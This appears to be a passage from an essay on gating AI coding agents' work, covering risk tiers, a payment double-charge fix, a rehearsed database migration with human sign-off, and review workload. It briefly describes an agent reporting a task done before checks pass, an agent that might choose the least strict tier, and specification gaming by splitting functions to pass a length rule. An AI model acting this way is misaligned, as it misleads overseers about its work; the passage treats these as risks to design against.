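| Correct a typo on the help page | A confusing sentence for an hour | The site builds, and only the text of that page changed | None |
| Add a filter to the order list | A broken page until the old version is back | Type check, full test suite and held-out tests | None, or a short code review |
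| Change payment code | Wrong charges, which refunds only partly offset | The same, plus an independent verifier's tests, generated failures and retries, and planted faults | An engineer who knows payments reviews the code and approves the deployment |
| Migrate production data | Permanent loss of customer data | The same for the script, plus a rehearsal on a recent copy and a tested way back | The person responsible for the data signs off on one run |

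In the payment tier, a formal proof could replace some of the tests.

A program outside the agent should assign the tier, based on the changed files and the credentials the deployment needs, because an agent that chose its own tier could choose the least strict. If a change belongs to several tiers, the strictest applies. A text edit can also be risky, for example if it changes a price or the terms of sale. Any edit to the tier rules needs a person's approval.

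The aviation standard DO-178C works similarly. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains that the severity of a possible failure determines the software's minimum level. The developer should then meet every objective for that level. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, 71 objectives apply if a failure could be catastrophic, 69 if hazardous, 62 if major, 26 if minor and none if it would not affect safety. The largest increase is from minor to major, so most of the objectives apply even to software whose failure would not put lives at stake.

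The level is assigned to the software, so a one-line edit to a critical system doesn't lower it. The FAA asks for a *change impact analysis* to determine what the edit affects and what the developer must verify again. Meta's risk score predicts how likely a particular change is to cause trouble. The shop can use both by setting the minimum tier by severity and using a risk score only to raise it. If the score could also lower the tier, a model that wrongly rated a payment change as harmless could remove the checks that would have caught its mistake.

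### A payment fix from start to finish

Some of the shop's customers have paid twice because their connection dropped and the app sent the payment again. The owner asks an agent to fix this and then merge the resulting duplicate payment records in the production database.

The fix belongs in the payment tier, so the owner and an engineer first approve a specification. The app creates a key when a customer presses "Pay" and reuses it for every retry. The server must then follow these rules:

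- Requests with the same key and amount produce one charge, even if they arrive together or the server crashes halfway.
- A repeated key with a different amount produces an error and no new charge.
- Different keys produce separate charges, because a customer may want to buy the same thing twice.

The required checks include the existing tests, held-out tests and thousands of generated sequences of payments, crashes and retries. A simulated payment provider counts the charges. The tests must also fail when a tool removes the code that compares keys.

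The agent's first version looks reasonable:

```
if not payments.exists(key):
    provider.charge(card, amount)
    payments.save(key)
```

The code handles an ordinary retry correctly, and the agent reports that the task is done, but the gate rejects the change because two checks failed. In the first, two requests arrived together and both looked for the key before either had saved it, so the customer paid twice. In the second, the server crashed after the charge but before the last line ran, so the retry charged the card again.

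The second version reserves the key before charging and also sends it to the provider:

```
if payments.reserve(key, amount):
    result = provider.charge(card, amount, key)
    payments.finish(key, result)
else:
    return or recover the earlier result
```

The database allows only one request to reserve a given key. If a crash leaves a reservation without a result, the server sends the provider the same key again, and the provider returns the original charge instead of making a new one. All required checks pass on commit `b81d0f3`, and the gate closes the coding task.

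The simulated provider is programmed to recognise repeated keys. That the real one also does so is an assumption about the environment, so the engineer checks it in the provider's test mode before approving the deployment. Restoring the old version would bring back the double charges, so if the new code causes trouble, the fallback is to switch off automatic retries and ask customers to check their orders before paying again.

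The fix has to go live before anyone merges the records, or new duplicates could appear during the merge. The agent then writes a migration script as a separate task. Its first version merges records with the same order and amount, and finds 1,240 such pairs in a fresh copy of the database. But the rehearsal fails a check that compares the result with the provider's statement, because 60 charges no longer have a record. In those 60 pairs, the customers really had paid twice, and merging the records would have hidden that the shop owed them money.

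The corrected script merges two records only if both refer to the same charge. In the second rehearsal, it merges 1,180 pairs, leaves the other 60 alone and redirects invoices to the remaining records. It first saves all 2,360 original records in an archive, and a reverse script restores them exactly. The owner receives this request:

> This change would merge 1,180 pairs of duplicate payment records in the live database, using the script from commit `c27e9a4`. In the rehearsal, every charge kept a record, and the reverse script restored all 2,360 originals. Another 60 pairs are real double charges and will not change. The agent has not checked whether the accountant's spreadsheet uses the old record numbers. Approval covers one run before 06:00 tomorrow.

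The owner calls the accountant, who doesn't use those numbers, and approves the merge. Just before running it, the deployment system locks the records and counts the pairs again. If it finds 1,181, it stops, because a new pair probably means the payment fix isn't working.

The rollback plan changes with time:

| When | Way back |
|---|---|
| During the run | The database applies the whole merge or none of it, so a failed comparison cancels everything |
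| The next 90 days | An engineer pauses refunds and runs the reverse script, which the owner approved together with the merge |
| After 90 days | None, if someone has deleted the archive, so that deletion needs its own sign-off |

The archive makes the merge reversible only inside the database. If staff issue a refund based on a wrongly merged record, restoring the record won't bring the money back. That is one reason to require approval even when the restore process has been tested. The 60 refunds are a separate approval request because they send money to customers.

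### 6,000 prompts or four sign-offs

The agent may have run hundreds of commands during this job, but only a few steps needed a person's decision. Across a larger company, the difference adds up. Suppose agents make 200 changes a day with 30 commands each, and 2% of the changes contain one irreversible step:

$$200 \times 30 = 6{,}000 \qquad\qquad 200 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 4$$

If every command needs approval, people get 6,000 prompts a day. Reviewing them at ten seconds each takes almost 17 hours, and ten seconds isn't long enough to judge a migration. By contrast, four sign-offs at ten minutes each take 40 minutes.

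This works only if the rule picks out the right steps. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 5,996 commands, people get about 60 unnecessary requests a day on top of the four that matter. If it misses 1% of the irreversible steps, about ten a year will run without approval, assuming 250 working days. Placing the gate in the deployment system or at the payment provider helps with both problems, because relatively few commands go through those systems and the dangerous ones have to.

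Sign-offs are also only part of the human work. If 20 of the 200 changes need a careful half-hour code review, the reviews take ten hours a day, 15 times as long as the sign-offs. If the number of changes triples, they take 30 hours. The company can hire more reviewers, improve the automatic evidence so that fewer changes need review, or limit how many changes the agents submit. Otherwise, the reviews will probably get shorter or stop.

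### Work without a clear test

The checks for the payment fix could count charges. Nobody can count whether a checkout page is pleasant to use, but parts of such a task can still become checks:

| Work | What a program can check | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Interface design | Text has enough contrast, buttons work from the keyboard, and nothing overlaps on a small screen | Whether customers understand which address they are choosing |
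| Readability | Formatting, unused code and very long functions | Whether the names and structure help a newcomer understand the code |
| Architecture | The checkout page never reads the payment database directly, and no modules depend on each other in a circle | Whether the design will suit the changes the shop expects next year |

Screenshots can show that a page has changed, but not whether it looks better. Timing customers as they change their delivery address gives useful evidence about the design, though it takes longer than a test suite and needs real people.

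Turning judgement into a number also invites specification gaming. If the gate rejects functions longer than 50 lines, an agent can pass by splitting one clear function into five confusing ones. Such a limit works better as a trigger for review than as a definition of readable code.

A language model can help reviewers decide where to look. The one in RADAR flags major structural changes as a sign of risk, which rules out automatic approval. This is a sensible use of a model because a false alarm only leads to an extra review. Letting the model certify that an architecture is good would bring back the problem the completion gate was meant to solve, which is accepting work on a model's judgment instead of machine-checked evidence.

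If a task needs judgement, the gate should mark it "checks passed, awaiting review" instead of "done". A named reviewer then accepts or rejects a specific commit. If they accept it, the gate should record that this person accepted the design, not that a program verified it. The decision is easier if the reviewer is asked a precise question, such as "Can you tell where this parcel will go?" rather than "Is the new page good?"

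The team can also split the task so that the measurable part doesn't have to wait. In the shop, an agent can finish the code that stores several addresses while the owner chooses between two page designs. The design task stays open until the owner chooses, even if every test passes on both designs.
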